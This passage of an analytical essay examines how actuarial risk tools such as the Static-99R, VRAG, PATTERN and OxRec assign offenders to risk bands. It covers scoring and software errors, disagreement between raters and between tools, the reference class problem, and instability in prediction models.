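Helmus and colleagues recommend that evaluators usually report the band alongside the percentile, relative risk and expected reoffending rate. A man who scores 4 on the Static-99R, for example, is at Level IVa, "above average risk". His score is higher than those of 74% of men convicted of sexual offences, and his risk is nearly twice that of a man with the median score. About nine in 100 men with his score will face a new charge or conviction for a sexual offence within five years.

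All of these statements are correct, but they leave different impressions. Helmus and colleagues report that readers tend to perceive the most risk when given levels or risk ratios, and the least when given reoffending rates. An evaluator working for the prosecution could choose "above average", and one working for the defence could choose the 91 men. Requiring evaluators to report both makes this kind of selection harder. Helmus and colleagues also suggest writing "Level IVa", with or without the words "above average risk", because such phrases provoke emotional reactions, but this helps only readers who know what Level IVa is.

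There is less evidence on whether the combination improves decisions. Helmus and colleagues cite a 2018 conference paper for the view that presenting all the figures together may best help readers tell people apart. Hilton, Carter and colleagues (2008), in *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?*, found no benefit from adding verbal terms to probabilities. In their experiment, 60 forensic clinicians disagreed about what the terms meant, and the terms made no difference to their hypothetical decisions once they had the numbers. The clinicians' verbal estimates for one group of offenders also shifted when they compared it with another group. An experiment with only 60 people could easily have missed a small effect, but the results give no sign that labels help clinicians who already have a number, or that they do much harm.

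Jurors seem to need the label more than clinicians do, and the same report often has to serve both. Giving the label with a percentage is a sensible default, provided the percentage is for the man's exact score. An evaluator who writes "Level IVb, 18% to 49%" doesn't restore the information that the band removed. If the evaluator writes "Level IVb, about 18%", the court learns which rule applies to the man and that he is at the bottom of the level.

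### Testing whether bands improve decisions

These experiments measured perceptions and hypothetical choices, so they can't show which format prevents more violence or more needless detentions. Researchers could get closer by using the files of prisoners released years ago whose later records are known. Parole board members would read the files without the outcomes and decide whom to release. The researchers would randomly assign each member to see a band, a probability, or both. A fourth group would see the band with a fixed rule, such as releasing everyone below Level IVb, because much of the case for bands depends on having a rule.

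Before anyone read a file, the researchers and the board would agree how many needless detentions are as bad as one new violent offence. They could then add up the harm from each group's decisions and count how often two members reached the same decision on the same file. The files should come from a place where nearly everybody was released at the end of a fixed sentence. Otherwise the sample would leave out the people earlier boards had kept in prison, and nobody would know what they would have done if released.

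The result would also depend on where the decision threshold fell. If it fell at a cut-off between bands, bands should lead to better decisions if members struggle with numbers. If it fell in the middle of a band, probabilities would have the advantage, provided members used them. If members given probabilities still made worse decisions in that second case, that would be strong evidence for bands.

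A live trial would be more convincing. Probation is a better setting than parole because the people are already in the community and their outcomes can be observed whatever the officer decides. Officers would receive either bands or probabilities and use them to allocate visits and treatment. But if the better format lowered reoffending from 10% to 8%, a trial would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it assigned whole offices rather than individuals to a format. That total of 6,400 is nearly as many as the 7,244 people behind the Static-99R's five-year rates, whom the researchers had to assemble from 12 separate samples.

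## How often scoring and software errors move people into another band

Whether a report gives Daniel a band or a probability, it relies on a score that a person or program worked out. Some scoring errors are random. One assessor reads a vague item more strictly than another, and over many cases the scores come out too high about as often as too low. Other errors are systematic and shift scores for the same kinds of people in the same direction every time, as when a programmer types in the wrong weight. A second assessor will often expose a random error, but will repeat the error caused by a wrong weight if both assessors use the same program.

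### Scores near a cut-off

The standard error of measurement describes the random part. If many assessors scored the same man independently, their scores would scatter around an average, which test theorists call his true score. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of that scatter:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

Here SD is the standard deviation of recorded scores across the assessed population, and reliability is the share of the variation in those scores that comes from real differences between people. With an SD of 10 and a reliability of .90, the standard error is 10 × √0.10, or 3.2 points. A man whose true score is 2 points below a cut-off is 0.63 standard errors below it. If the errors follow a bell curve, an assessor will record him above the cut-off about 26% of the time. For a man 6 points below, the chance is about 3%.

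| Reliability | Standard error when SD is 10 | Chance of landing above the cut-off from 2 points below | The same from 6 points below | Share of all people on the wrong side of a cut-off at the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .90 | 3.2 | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| .80 | 4.5 | 33% | 9% | 15% |
| .60 | 6.3 | 38% | 17% | 22% |

The last column assumes that true scores also follow a bell curve, and it covers a single cut-off placed where scores are most crowded. Two assessors would disagree more often than one assessor errs, because either can be wrong. At a reliability of .90, they would put about 14% of people on different sides of the cut-off. Adding cut-offs also increases band errors. With two more, one 10 points above the average and one 10 points below, there are four bands, and about 22% of people land in the wrong one even at a reliability of .90, nearly all of them one band out.

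Rudner (2001), in *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees*, shows how to calculate the proportion of such errors in a school exam. For each possible true score, the examiner calculates the chance that the recorded score falls on the other side of the pass mark, multiplies it by the share of examinees with that true score, and adds up the results. In an example with 50 questions and a pass mark near the 40th percentile, 11.5% of examinees ended up on the wrong side. Rudner gives the test's reliability as .92, but the example's standard error of 0.393, on a scale with an SD of 1, corresponds to about .85 in the formula above. A test with a reliability of .92 would misclassify about 9%.

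A court sees only the recorded score, so it has to reason from that score back to the true one. Suppose the average score is 50, the cut-off for "high" is 60, and an assessor records a man at 62. With a reliability of .90, the chance that his true score is below 60 is about 39%. That is well above the 26% in the table, because more people have true scores just below this cut-off than just above it, and some of them get recorded scores that are too high.

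Repeated assessments can reduce misclassification or increase it, depending on how the scores are used. If a man's true score is 2 points above the cut-off, one assessor has a 26% chance of recording him below it, but the chance that at least one of three independent assessors does so is 60%. A defence lawyer who commissions three reports and discloses only the lowest will usually get him out of the high band. If the court averages the three scores instead, the chance that he falls below the cut-off is 14%.

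The standard error doesn't include mistakes that every assessor shares. If Daniel's file is missing the page about his breach of probation, every assessor who reads it will score him three points too low. Their average, which test theorists call his "true score", will be three points too low as well.

### Many wrong bands, nearly the same ranking

In *Sensitivity of Error*, Ho, Shlosberg and Lesneskie (2018) added simulated human mistakes to two sets of risk data and concluded that the tools were highly sensitive to them. In closely related simulations, errors in 10% of the risk information changed 25% to 40% of the classifications. Yet random errors hardly reduced the tools' validity, and the bands' reoffending rates moved only slightly towards the average.

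Errors add up because a score combines many items. If each of ten yes-or-no items has a 10% chance of being wrong, 65% of people have at least one wrong answer. Some mistakes cancel out and others don't change the person's band, but a large minority of people still cross a cut-off.

The VRAG table shows why scoring errors may do so little to the ranking. If all 618 men start in their correct bands, and errors then move a random 15% of each band up by one and another 15% down by one, almost 30% of the men end up in the wrong band. (Men in the top and bottom bands can move only one way.) But the AUC falls only from .76 to .75. The rate in band 9 drops from 100% to 91% and the rate in band 8 from 76% to 70%, while the rate in band 1 rises from 0% to about 4.5%. No other band's rate changes by much more than two percentage points. The men who moved have risks similar to those of the men already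 in their new bands, and in the middle of the table the arrivals from above and below largely offset each other.

Critics can therefore cite these simulations to show that a third of the people may get the wrong label, and defenders can cite them to show that the labels predict almost as well as before. The clerk's errors matter far more to the men who change bands. A man who drops from band 5 to band 4 gets a forecast of 19% instead of 34%, although nothing about him has changed.

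In the simulations, tools were also less sensitive to error if they had yes-or-no items, lower weights, more items and fewer bands. Lower weights help because one mistake then changes the total less. Fewer bands help because there are fewer cut-offs to cross, but they also make the tool less able to distinguish between people with different risks. A tool with a single band would never make a band error, but it couldn't distinguish between them at all.

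The 10% was an assumption, so the simulations don't show how often real assessors make mistakes. They also covered random error, and a mistake that always affects the same group could damage the ranking more.

### What happens when two evaluators score the same man

The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment* cites a review in which fewer than 4% of studies evaluating risk tools examined agreement between raters. Studies that do examine it usually report an intraclass correlation, which estimates reliability.

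Reviews of the research put agreement between evaluators on the Static-99R at .84 to .95, according to *Assessing the Dimensional Structure and Measurement Invariance of STABLE-2007 Scores*. Researchers can retrain or replace an assessor whose scores are erratic, but a prison system with hundreds of staff can't easily do so. *Implications of Static-99 Field Reliability Findings for Score Use and Reporting* (2012) examined routine scoring of the original Static-99 for 600 offenders in Texas and 135 in New Jersey. The correlations between evaluators' scores were .79 in Texas and .88 in New Jersey. Correlations that high are usually considered strong, yet the two evaluators gave different total scores to about 45% of the offenders in each state.

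The same 45% can go with two different correlations because a correlation also depends on how far apart the scores are and how varied the offenders are. A court therefore can't convert a correlation into a rate of disagreement without more information. The bell-curve formula gives only a rough estimate. If Static-99 scores have an SD of about 2, a reliability of .79 implies that roughly 70% of pairs should differ. The actual figure was lower, so the evaluators agreed exactly more often than the formula predicts, and some of the differences between their scores must have been large.

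How many of those disagreements put a man in another band depends on how wide the bands are. Each Static-99 score from 0 to 5 has its own reoffending rate, so for most men a one-point difference changes the forecast. On the Static-99R, which now uses five levels, many one-point differences leave a man in the same level because only four of the one-point steps cross a boundary. Two evaluators who score a man 1 and 3 both call him average, but if they score him 3 and 4, one calls him average and the other above average.

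Scores also seem to be least reliable where the decisions are most serious. *Does field reliability for Static-99 scores decrease as scores increase?* compared offenders' first scores with their most recent ones. The two were identical for more than 60% of the men who first scored 2 or lower, but for only about 40% of those who first scored 6. Among men in the high-risk range, about 30% of the pairs differed by two points or more. Some of this difference is expected, because men with high first scores are more likely to have been scored too high, and their second scores will tend to be lower. But the error still matters when a man faces indefinite commitment on the basis of his first score.

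Raters disagree more on items that need clinical judgment than on items from a criminal record. *Reliability of risk assessment measures used in sexually violent predator proceedings* reports agreement in American civil commitment cases of .78 for the Static-99, .74 for the Minnesota Sex Offender Screening Tool–Revised, and .60 for the PCL-R, the psychopathy checklist on which Cooke and Michie based their 2010 argument. All three figures were lower than those in the tools' manuals. At .60, the standard error is 63% of the SD (bottom row of the table above), so a cut-off on the PCL-R would misplace about twice as many people as one on a scale with a reliability of .90.

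In commitment proceedings, each side can hire its own expert, and an expert's scores may drift towards the side that is paying. Psychologists call this adversarial allegiance, and Palo Alto University's *But does it actually work* lists it among the pressures that evaluators face outside research. In one group of American commitment cases, agreement on actuarial tools, including the Static-99, was only .58 to .64. Suppose a man's correct Static-99R score is 5. If the prosecution's expert scores him one point too high and the defence's expert one point too low, the court hears 6 and 4. The five-year rates for those scores are 17.6% and 9.2%, and a score of 6 puts him in the top level. A second opinion from a colleague of the prosecution's expert wouldn't help much if the prosecution hires both.

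According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, Duwe and Rocque (2017) compared manual scoring of the Minnesota state prisons' own tool with automated scoring from existing records. Staff scored consistently, with correlations of .81 to .94, but the automated scores still predicted reoffending better. Duwe and Rocque then divided the male prisoners' assessments into five groups. Where agreement was only "good" by the usual standard, between .60 and .74, the manual scores' AUC was .05 lower than the automated scores'.

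This loss is bigger than the simulations suggest, and slightly bigger than the loss from merging the VRAG's nine bands into three. Part of it may come from the cases themselves, since people with confusing records could be hard both to score and to predict. Duwe and Rocque estimated that scoring by hand at this level of agreement would add more than 1,000 classification errors a year among the roughly 8,000 people leaving Minnesota's prisons. They were counting errors in predicting outcomes, so the figure doesn't measure how many prisoners were in the wrong band.

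Their remedy was to automate the scoring and to replace questions such as whether someone is a "social isolate" with facts such as whether the person had any prison visits. They calculated that each dollar spent on automation would return nearly 22 dollars within five years. Automation removes the differences between assessors, but a mistake in the program gives a wrong score to everyone it affects, with no second assessor to disagree.

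### Mistakes in the US federal prison tool

The four risk levels for US federal prisoners come from the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, or PATTERN. It has two scales for men and two for women, one for any reoffending and one for violent reoffending. A prisoner's level is the higher of the two results. Congress set the developers a deadline, and a government shutdown left them less time to meet it. In 2020 the Justice Department hired two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to check the tool. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) lists their findings.

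Some of the mistakes were misprints in the published scoring rules. On the men's violence scale, the item for time since the last serious infraction gave 0, 2, 4 or 6 points when it should have given 0, 1, 2 or 3. The women's general scale had the reverse mistake. On the women's violence scale, criminal history was worth up to 20 points instead of 10. The low band on that scale runs from 3 to 19 and the medium band from 20 to 25, so a woman with the maximum points for criminal history and a correct total of 12 would have scored 22 and moved from low to medium.

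The published rules also contained a misprinted cut-off. They put men with fewer than 11 points on the general scale in the minimum band, but the developers' analyses had used fewer than 9, so a man with 9 or 10 points could be recorded as minimum instead of low. This error probably mattered less than the others, since prisoners in either band can use their credits towards early release.

Other mistakes were in the data the developers used to calculate the weights. They meant to count the programmes each prisoner completed, but counted those the prisoner took part in. Each day of work in the prison industries counted as a separate work programme, so two days were enough for the maximum score on that item. People who had finished both residential and non-residential drug treatment got credit only for the non-residential kind. The developers also measured age and 11 other items at release,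 although prison staff have to score them months or years earlier. Staff mostly scored these items as the manual described, so they were applying weights calculated for somewhat different items.

A mistake in one item can distort the weights of all the others, because the model estimates them together. The consultants corrected the items and re-estimated the weights on the original training sample, and 37 of the 60 weights changed. They then set new band limits that reproduced the old distribution of prisoners as closely as possible, and scored everyone in custody on 28 November 2020 with both versions.

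| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners compared | 122,891 | 7,778 |
| In a different level | 10.9% | 9.8% |
| From low to medium or high | 2,337 | 248 |
| From medium to low | 2,793 | 100 |
| Total crossing the low–medium line | 5,130 (4.2%) | 348 (4.5%) |

The line between low and medium matters most because it determines whether a prisoner can use the credits. Among the men, 6,680 moved to a higher level and 6,730 to a lower one, so the total in each level looked much the same as before. The consultants had set the limits partly to keep these totals similar. A manager who checked only the totals would have noticed little, even though more than 13,000 men had moved.

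Scoring errors do not account for all of these changes, because the new version had re-estimated weights as well as corrected rules. The Attorney General had not approved this version. When the department counted only the effect of correcting the misprints, 1,745 prisoners changed level, or 1.3% of those in custody, compared with 14,170 under the re-estimated version. The first release of the review included a promise to reassess all 14,170, but a revised text limited this to the 1,745.

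WUNC reported in *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners* that about 14,000 people were in the "wrong" categories. Of these, 1,745 are clear cases of band error, because the approved rules, correctly applied, would have put them in a different band. For most of the others, staff had correctly applied faulty weights. The 14,000 figure is a fair measure of how much the developers' mistakes mattered if the re-estimated version of the tool is better. But it measures disagreement between two versions, and the Justice Department later changed the cut-offs again.

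The National Institute of Justice wrote that the errors had not affected anyone's ability to earn credits, because the pandemic had already stopped prisoners from taking part in the programmes. But the prison system was also using the PATTERN level, among other factors, to decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. The review doesn't give the number of people the errors kept in prison.

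The developers had tested PATTERN with the correct weights and reported AUCs between .77 and .79. Those tests could not have revealed that the printed rules were different, so the good results did not guarantee that staff were using the tool that had been tested.

### Swapped formulas in Dutch probation

OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) estimates the chance that someone will reoffend within one or two years. Probation officers in the Netherlands enter 13 characteristics, such as age, previous violence and drug use, and the program returns percentages and a band. According to the Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, a two-year risk of any reoffending is "medium" from 30% and "high" from 50%. For violent reoffending, the cut-offs are 10% and 30%. Officers use the results more than 43,500 times a year when they advise prosecutors and judges.

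The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) read the program's code and reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* that it had contained errors since the program's introduction in 2018. The program swapped the formulas for people in detention and people outside it, so it put the risk of detained people too low and that of everyone else too high. It also treated prisoners held for less than six months as if they had not been detained. The two mistakes cancelled out for these prisoners, so the program used the right formula for them.

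The weight for drug problems in the formula for general reoffending was wrong too: the program used 0.512 instead of 0.571. In a model of this type, the correct weight multiplies a person's rate of reoffending by e^0.571, or 1.77, and the incorrect one by 1.67. A drug user whose two-year risk should have been 50% would get about 48%, and would be placed in the "medium" band instead of "high".

To estimate the combined effect, the inspectors calculated the results with and without the faults for every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all.

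| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same band | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Band too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Band too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For any reoffending, the average error was about five percentage points when the program underestimated the risk and six when it overestimated it. The largest errors exceeded 15 points. Errors for violence were smaller because the two swapped formulas differ less for that outcome. Every percentage was at least slightly wrong, but most stayed within the correct band. For example, a person given 35% instead of 37% was still rated medium risk.

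The inspectors wrote that about 21% of cases would have had a different band for any reoffending, and about 6% for violence. These figures come from a simulation of possible combinations of answers, not from real people. A rare combination counts as much as a common one, so the share of actual clients in the wrong band could have been higher or lower. The 21% also covers more than the swapped formulas and the wrong weight, because the simulation included the effect of two characteristics that the Dutch version leaves out. That version treats everyone as free of severe mental illness and gives everyone the same fraction of the weight for a migrant background. Leaving out mental illness was a decision and not a programming mistake, although it puts the risk of people with psychosis too low.

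The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid press release *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) went further and said that the risk had been wrong in about a quarter of the recommendations, although nobody had counted recommendations. To count them, the probation service would have to run its stored answers through the corrected program, which would give a much better estimate than the simulation.

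The officers had little chance of catching the errors. They could depart from the OxRec result if they gave reasons, but the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that their final judgment matched it in about 80% of cases. According to their training material, their own judgment without the tool was no more reliable than tossing a coin. The screen showed the percentages and the band, but not the weights used to calculate them. An officer who thought a detained man's 34% looked low could not find out that the program had used the wrong formula.

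The inspectors reported their first findings to the probation service in July 2025. The service corrected the swap that autumn and paused the tool from 12 February 2026, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). During the pause, officers rely on structured professional judgment and on checks by colleagues. The ministry expected to report to parliament in autumn 2026 and said the service would verify all the software before using the OxRec again.

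The effect on past sentences will probably stay unknown. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), Struijs, a member of the Dutch parliament, asked how many violent offenders had got out early because of the errors. Van Bruggen, the state secretary, replied that it was impossible to establish afterwards whether officers would have given different advice, let alone whether courts would have decided differently, because nobody can reconstruct a human judgment.

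### Which errors the published rates already include

Imrey and Dawid's defence applies to an error only if that error was about as common among the people whose data produced the published rate. Ordinary disagreement over vague items comes closest to meeting this condition.

Field evaluators are often less consistent than researchers, though. In the simplest model, the differences in actual rates between scores shrink in proportion to reliability. If a developer's raters had a reliability of .90 and the field evaluators have .78, a score with a published rate 20 percentage points above the average should have an actual rate only about 17 points above it. That error is modest, smaller than the uncertainty in many bands' rates. It fits the meta-analysis of 15 field studies that Palo Alto University describes, which supported routine use of the Static-99R. One exception is a study of American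 commitment cases, in which the original Static-99 predicted sexual violence hardly better than chance (AUC of .55).

That argument doesn't cover adversarial allegiance. The published rate for a score of 6 doesn't come from men whom a prosecution expert scored up from 5 to 6. A single correction can't fix this, because the error runs in opposite directions for the two sides' experts.

Software errors are the clearest case in which a tool's published figures come from people who were scored differently from those being assessed. PATTERN's developers calculated their results with the correct points, but prison staff then used misprinted ones. OxRec's developers had adjusted the tool to Dutch data before the probation service began using its faulty program.

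If someone recalculates the rates while a stable software error is still in place, the new rates can account for the error. For example, if the Dutch probation service had followed up everyone the faulty program rated high, it could have given that band a correct average rate. But detained people would still have scored too low, so courts would have received well-calibrated forecasts from a tool that ranked people less accurately than it could have. Correcting the formula takes less work than a follow-up study and also improves the ranking.

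### Checks that would find the others

An agency can estimate how often assessors disagree by having a second assessor score a random sample of files without seeing the first score. About 200 files are enough to estimate a disagreement rate of 15% to within five percentage points. The agency should publish the share of people whom the two assessors put in different bands, and how many of those people had scores on opposite sides of a cut-off that changes a decision, because a judge can't work out either figure from a correlation of .79. A third person should also check some of the files against court and police records. Otherwise the audit will miss cases in which both assessors relied on the same incomplete file.

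Scoring everyone twice would be expensive, and most people are too far from a cut-off for a second score to matter. With a reliability of .90 and one important cut-off at the average, about a quarter of people score within one standard error of measurement of the cut-off. An agency could assess only those people again and average their two scores. It would have to include people on both sides of the cut-off, because if only those just above it can ask for a new score, some will drop below it by luck and nobody will move up.

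To catch software errors, a programmer who did not write the code should calculate by hand the results for a few dozen invented people before each release and compare them with the program's output. The set should include detained and non-detained people, every possible answer to every item, and people on both sides of each cut-off. Testing one invented detained man would have exposed the swapped OxRec formulas in 2018. The same check on PATTERN's printed scoring sheet would have found the doubled points for criminal history, as long as the programmer worked from the developers' original analysis and not from the sheet.

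A hand calculation would not have revealed that PATTERN's developers had counted each day's work as a separate programme, because it would have used the same weights based on that count as the code did. Outsiders found the error by reading the data definitions line by line. Comparing forecasts with outcomes can also uncover such faults, but only if the agency uses the scores its staff actually recorded and checks the main groups separately. In the Dutch case, the errors for detained and non-detained people went in opposite directions and could have partly cancelled out in the overall average.

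Agencies should also keep the answers to every item so that they can rescore people when they find a mistake, as the US prison system promised to do for the 1,745 people. Dutch probation officers already form their own view of a client's risk before they compare it with the OxRec. If the software had required them to record that view before showing the result, the state secretary could have told parliament how often a wrong band had changed an officer's mind.

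## Whether another tool or model would put the same person in the same band

Even if Daniel's assessor makes no mistakes and the software works, another tool that predicts equally well could put him in a different band. An invented population shows why. Half its members drink heavily and half have a violent record, and people with one trait are no more likely to have the other. The risk of violence is 10% for people with neither trait, 30% for people with one, and 50% for people with both.

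Tool A uses only drinking. Half the drinkers also have a record, so the average risk is 40% for drinkers and 20% for everyone else. Tool B uses only the record and produces the same two rates. Both tools are perfectly calibrated and have the same AUC, yet they put half the population in different bands. A drinker with no record gets 40% from Tool A and 20% from Tool B. Both figures are correct averages for their groups, but an assessor who uses both tools knows that drinkers without a record have a risk of 30%.

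### The same offenders on several tools

Real tools share many items, so we might expect them to agree more often. *Different actuarial risk measures produce different risk rankings for sexual offenders* (Barbaree, Langton and Peacock, 2006) compared five tools, including the VRAG and the Static-99, on 262 sex offenders. On average, a man's highest and lowest percentile ranks were nearly 50 points apart. Random rankings would have produced an average gap of about 67 points.

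More than half of the men (55%) got a high-risk rating from at least one of the five tools, but all five agreed on "high" for only 3% and on "low" for 4%. An expert who scored each man on all five tools and reported only one result for each could therefore have called more than half of them high risk.

Barbaree and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how the tools represent general antisocial behaviour and sexual deviance. The RRASOR, one of the five, has only four items: earlier sexual offences, unrelated victims, male victims, and being under 25. A man with a long record of theft and fighting but only one sexual offence can score low on it and high on the VRAG. Both scores can be accurate, because the VRAG predicts violence of any kind and the RRASOR predicts sexual reoffending.

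That explanation doesn't work for two tools that predict the same outcome from similar items. *The RRASOR, Static-99R and Static-2002R All Add Incrementally to the Prediction* (Babchishin, Hanson and Helmus, 2011) compared the Static-99R with the Static-2002R, a related tool with 14 items, on 2,609 men. The scores correlated at .92, and the AUCs for sexual reoffending differed by only .002. The paper also defined the bands the same way for both tools. "Low" meant less than half the typical offender's rate of sexual reoffending, and "high" meant at least about twice that rate. The table shows how many men in each combination of bands committed another sexual offence over an average follow-up of eight years.

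| | Static-2002R low | Static-2002R moderate | Static-2002R high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-99R low | 7 of 244 (3%) | 0 of 5 | no men |
| Static-99R moderate | 10 of 160 (6%) | 146 of 1,360 (11%) | 10 of 49 (20%) |
| Static-99R high | no men | 63 of 285 (22%) | 174 of 506 (34%) |

The Static-99R and Static-2002R put 81% of the men in the same band and the other 499 in neighbouring ones. Most of this disagreement comes from the cut-offs. The Static-99R rated 791 men high and the Static-2002R only 555, probably in part because a cut-off between whole-number scores can't fall at exactly twice the typical rate. Even if both tools had ranked the men in the same order, 391 would have been in different bands because the two tools' bands differ in size.

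Of the 285 men in the table whom the Static-99R rated high and the Static-2002R rated moderate, 22% reoffended. That is close to the average of the overall rates for those two bands, which were 30% and 13%. Averaging the rates also comes within two percentage points for the group of 160 and the group of 49. These results don't support Vrieze and Grove's earlier argument that a conflict between two such tools is "a prima facie reason to disbelieve" either one, because each tool provided some information that the other lacked.

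The evidence from other tools is weaker. Babchishin and colleagues describe a study by Mills and Kroner in which three tools improved on one another's predictions for 140 offenders whose results were broadly consistent across the tools, but not for 69 whose results differed sharply. The second group was so small that the study could easily have missed a real improvement.

### Combining two forecasts

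When an assessor has to report conflicting results from different tools to a court, Barbaree and colleagues recommend averaging the person's percentile ranks. Babchishin and colleagues recommend averaging only when the tools measure similar things and predict the outcome about equally well, as the two Static tools do.

All four items in the RRASOR are also in the Static-99R. Yet among men with the same Static-99R score, each extra point on the RRASOR went with an 11% higher rate of sexual reoffending and a 17% lower rate of violent reoffending. If two men have the same Static-99R total, the one with the higher RRASOR score got more of his points from his sexual offences and fewer from his general criminal record, and the general record matters more for violence. Averaging the two scores would therefore give him the higher forecast of violence, when his should be lower. When nobody has tested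 how to combine two such tools, Babchishin and colleagues advise relying on the one in which the assessor has most confidence.

Averaging can also give too moderate a figure when the tools agree. In the invented population, both tools give a drinker with a violent record 40%, so the average is also 40%, but the correct figure is 50%. When two tools rely on different information, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. The two Static tools overlap so much that their agreement adds little. Of the men both tools rated high, 34% reoffended, compared with 30% of all the men one tool rated high and 33% of all those the other rated high.

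An average percentile has the same weakness. A man at the 90th percentile on all five tools has an average of 90, but fewer than 10% of men would average 90 or more, so his average ranks above the 90th percentile. A court would also need to know how often men with that average reoffend, which the tools' own tables can't show.

The most direct solution is to follow people who have been scored on both tools and publish the rate for each combination, as in the table above. An assessor could then report 22% for a man rated high on the Static-99R and moderate on the Static-2002R. Vrieze and Grove proposed using whole tools as the items of a larger tool. Babchishin and colleagues object that the larger tool would need its own manual and validation, and that assessors would soon tire of scoring nearly identical items several times.

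### Choosing the reference group

The drinker with no record belongs to at least three groups: drinkers (40%), people without a record (20%), and drinkers without a record (30%). Philosophers call the choice between such groups the reference class problem. Daniel's forecast also depends on the group. It is 31% as a member of the whole VRAG sample, 32% as a "Medium" and 35% as a member of band 5. Imrey and Dawid define a risk relative to a population of similar cases, but that definition doesn't specify which similarities should count.

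Using the narrowest group that fits everything relevant we know about Daniel would quickly leave too few men to estimate the group's rate precisely. If each further yes-or-no characteristic splits his band in half, the 116 men become 58, then 29, then about 15, then about seven. If two of seven men were violent again, the 95% interval for the group's rate would run from 8% to 64%. There is also no natural point at which to stop narrowing the group, because, as Imrey and Dawid point out, its members remain distinguishable however narrowly someone defines it.

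A regression model makes up for the shortage of data with assumptions, such as that a history of heavy drinking changes the odds by the same factor for everybody. It can then give a forecast for a combination of traits that hardly anyone in the sample had. But the forecast depends partly on those assumptions, and another statistician could reasonably choose different ones.

Some reference groups are still better than others. A board that knows about both the drinking and the record shouldn't use the 40% for drinkers, because that figure leaves out the record, which is relevant. Several groups are legitimate only while they rest on different information that nobody has yet combined, or while the data can't show which is better.

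### Five models of the same patients

Models can disagree even when they use the same items and data. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, used five methods to estimate which of 6,087 patients with leg symptoms had a blood clot in a deep vein. All five models used the same six predictors, including age, cancer and the result of a blood test. Ordinary logistic regression, ridge regression (which shrinks the weights to avoid overfitting) and a neural network each had an AUC of .84. The random forest had an AUC of .81, and the support vector machine had an AUC of .82.

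The researchers set the cut-off at 2% because missing a clot can be fatal. For one patient, the random forest gave 0%, ordinary regression 1.1%, the neural network 1.2%, ridge regression 2.8% and the support vector machine 10%. Whether this patient counted as likely to have a clot therefore depended on the developers' choice of method. Machine learning researchers call it predictive multiplicity when models that perform about equally well overall give different predictions for the same people.

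Outcomes can show that some of these models were wrong near the cut-off. About 2% of the patients whom ordinary regression put below 2% had a clot, compared with about 5% of those whom the neural network put below 2%. Ridge regression put nobody below 2%, so it would have ruled out no one. The three models had equal AUCs despite these differences, so someone choosing between them should also check calibration around the cut-off.

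Another patient got 36% from ordinary regression and 3% from the random forest. That gap is much larger, but it doesn't affect the decision because both figures are above 2%.

### Refitting one model many times

A single method can also produce many different models, because the developers could have drawn a different sample. They usually can't collect hundreds of new samples, but they can imitate the process with a technique called bootstrapping. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, set out the steps:

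1. Build the model on the original sample of n people and calculate everyone's probability.
2. Draw n people at random from that sample, putting each person back before the next draw. Some people will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
3. Build a new model on the people drawn, repeating every step of the original method, including any selection of predictors.
4. Use the new model to calculate a probability for everyone in the original sample.
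5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.

Each person then has at least 200 new probabilities, and the middle 95% of them form an uncertainty interval. The classification instability index is the share of a person's new probabilities that fall on the other side of a cut-off from the original one.

Redrawing only the 116 men in Daniel's band gives almost the same interval as Wilson's formula did. With a cut-off of 40%, his index would be about one in seven, the share of redrawn rates that are 40% or higher. A full bootstrap would also recalculate the weights of the twelve items, so Daniel's score could change too, and the spread would probably be wider.

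Riley and colleagues demonstrated the method on 40,830 people who had had a heart attack, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. They built one model on the full group and another on a random sample of 500, 35 of whom died. Both models used the same eight predictors.

| | Built on 40,830 people | Built on 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| c-statistic (equivalent to the AUC) | .80 | .82 |
| Deaths per predictor | about 356 | about 4 |
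| Range for someone given a 20% risk | 15% to 25% | about 0% to 80% |
| Average change in a person's risk when refitted | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |

The small model looked slightly better by the usual measure, the c-statistic (AUC), which was also fairly stable, with 95% of the refitted models scoring between .77 and .82. Yet with a cut-off of 10%, some people it gave a 20% risk had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below the cut-off when the model was refitted. A court can therefore learn very little from a tool's AUC about how much one defendant's forecast depends on who happened to be in the sample.

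The VRAG was built with data on 192 violent reoffenders for its twelve items, or 16 per item. That is four times the ratio for the small heart-attack model but far below the ratio for the large one. If the VRAG's developers also tried and rejected other items, 16 per item overstates how much data supported the tool, because the choice of items also depended on the sample.

Bootstrapping can only reuse the sample it starts from. To see how far estimates differ from a known true risk, Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, simulated a population in which one predictor determined everyone's risk and ten others were irrelevant. They then built 1,000 models, each on a new sample of 100 people. For one person whose true risk was about 50%, the estimates ranged from 14% to 85%. The models' average forecasts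 for the whole population varied much less, with 95% of these averages falling between 42% and 58%. With samples of 5,000, most estimates for a person with a true risk of 50% were within about ten percentage points of it.

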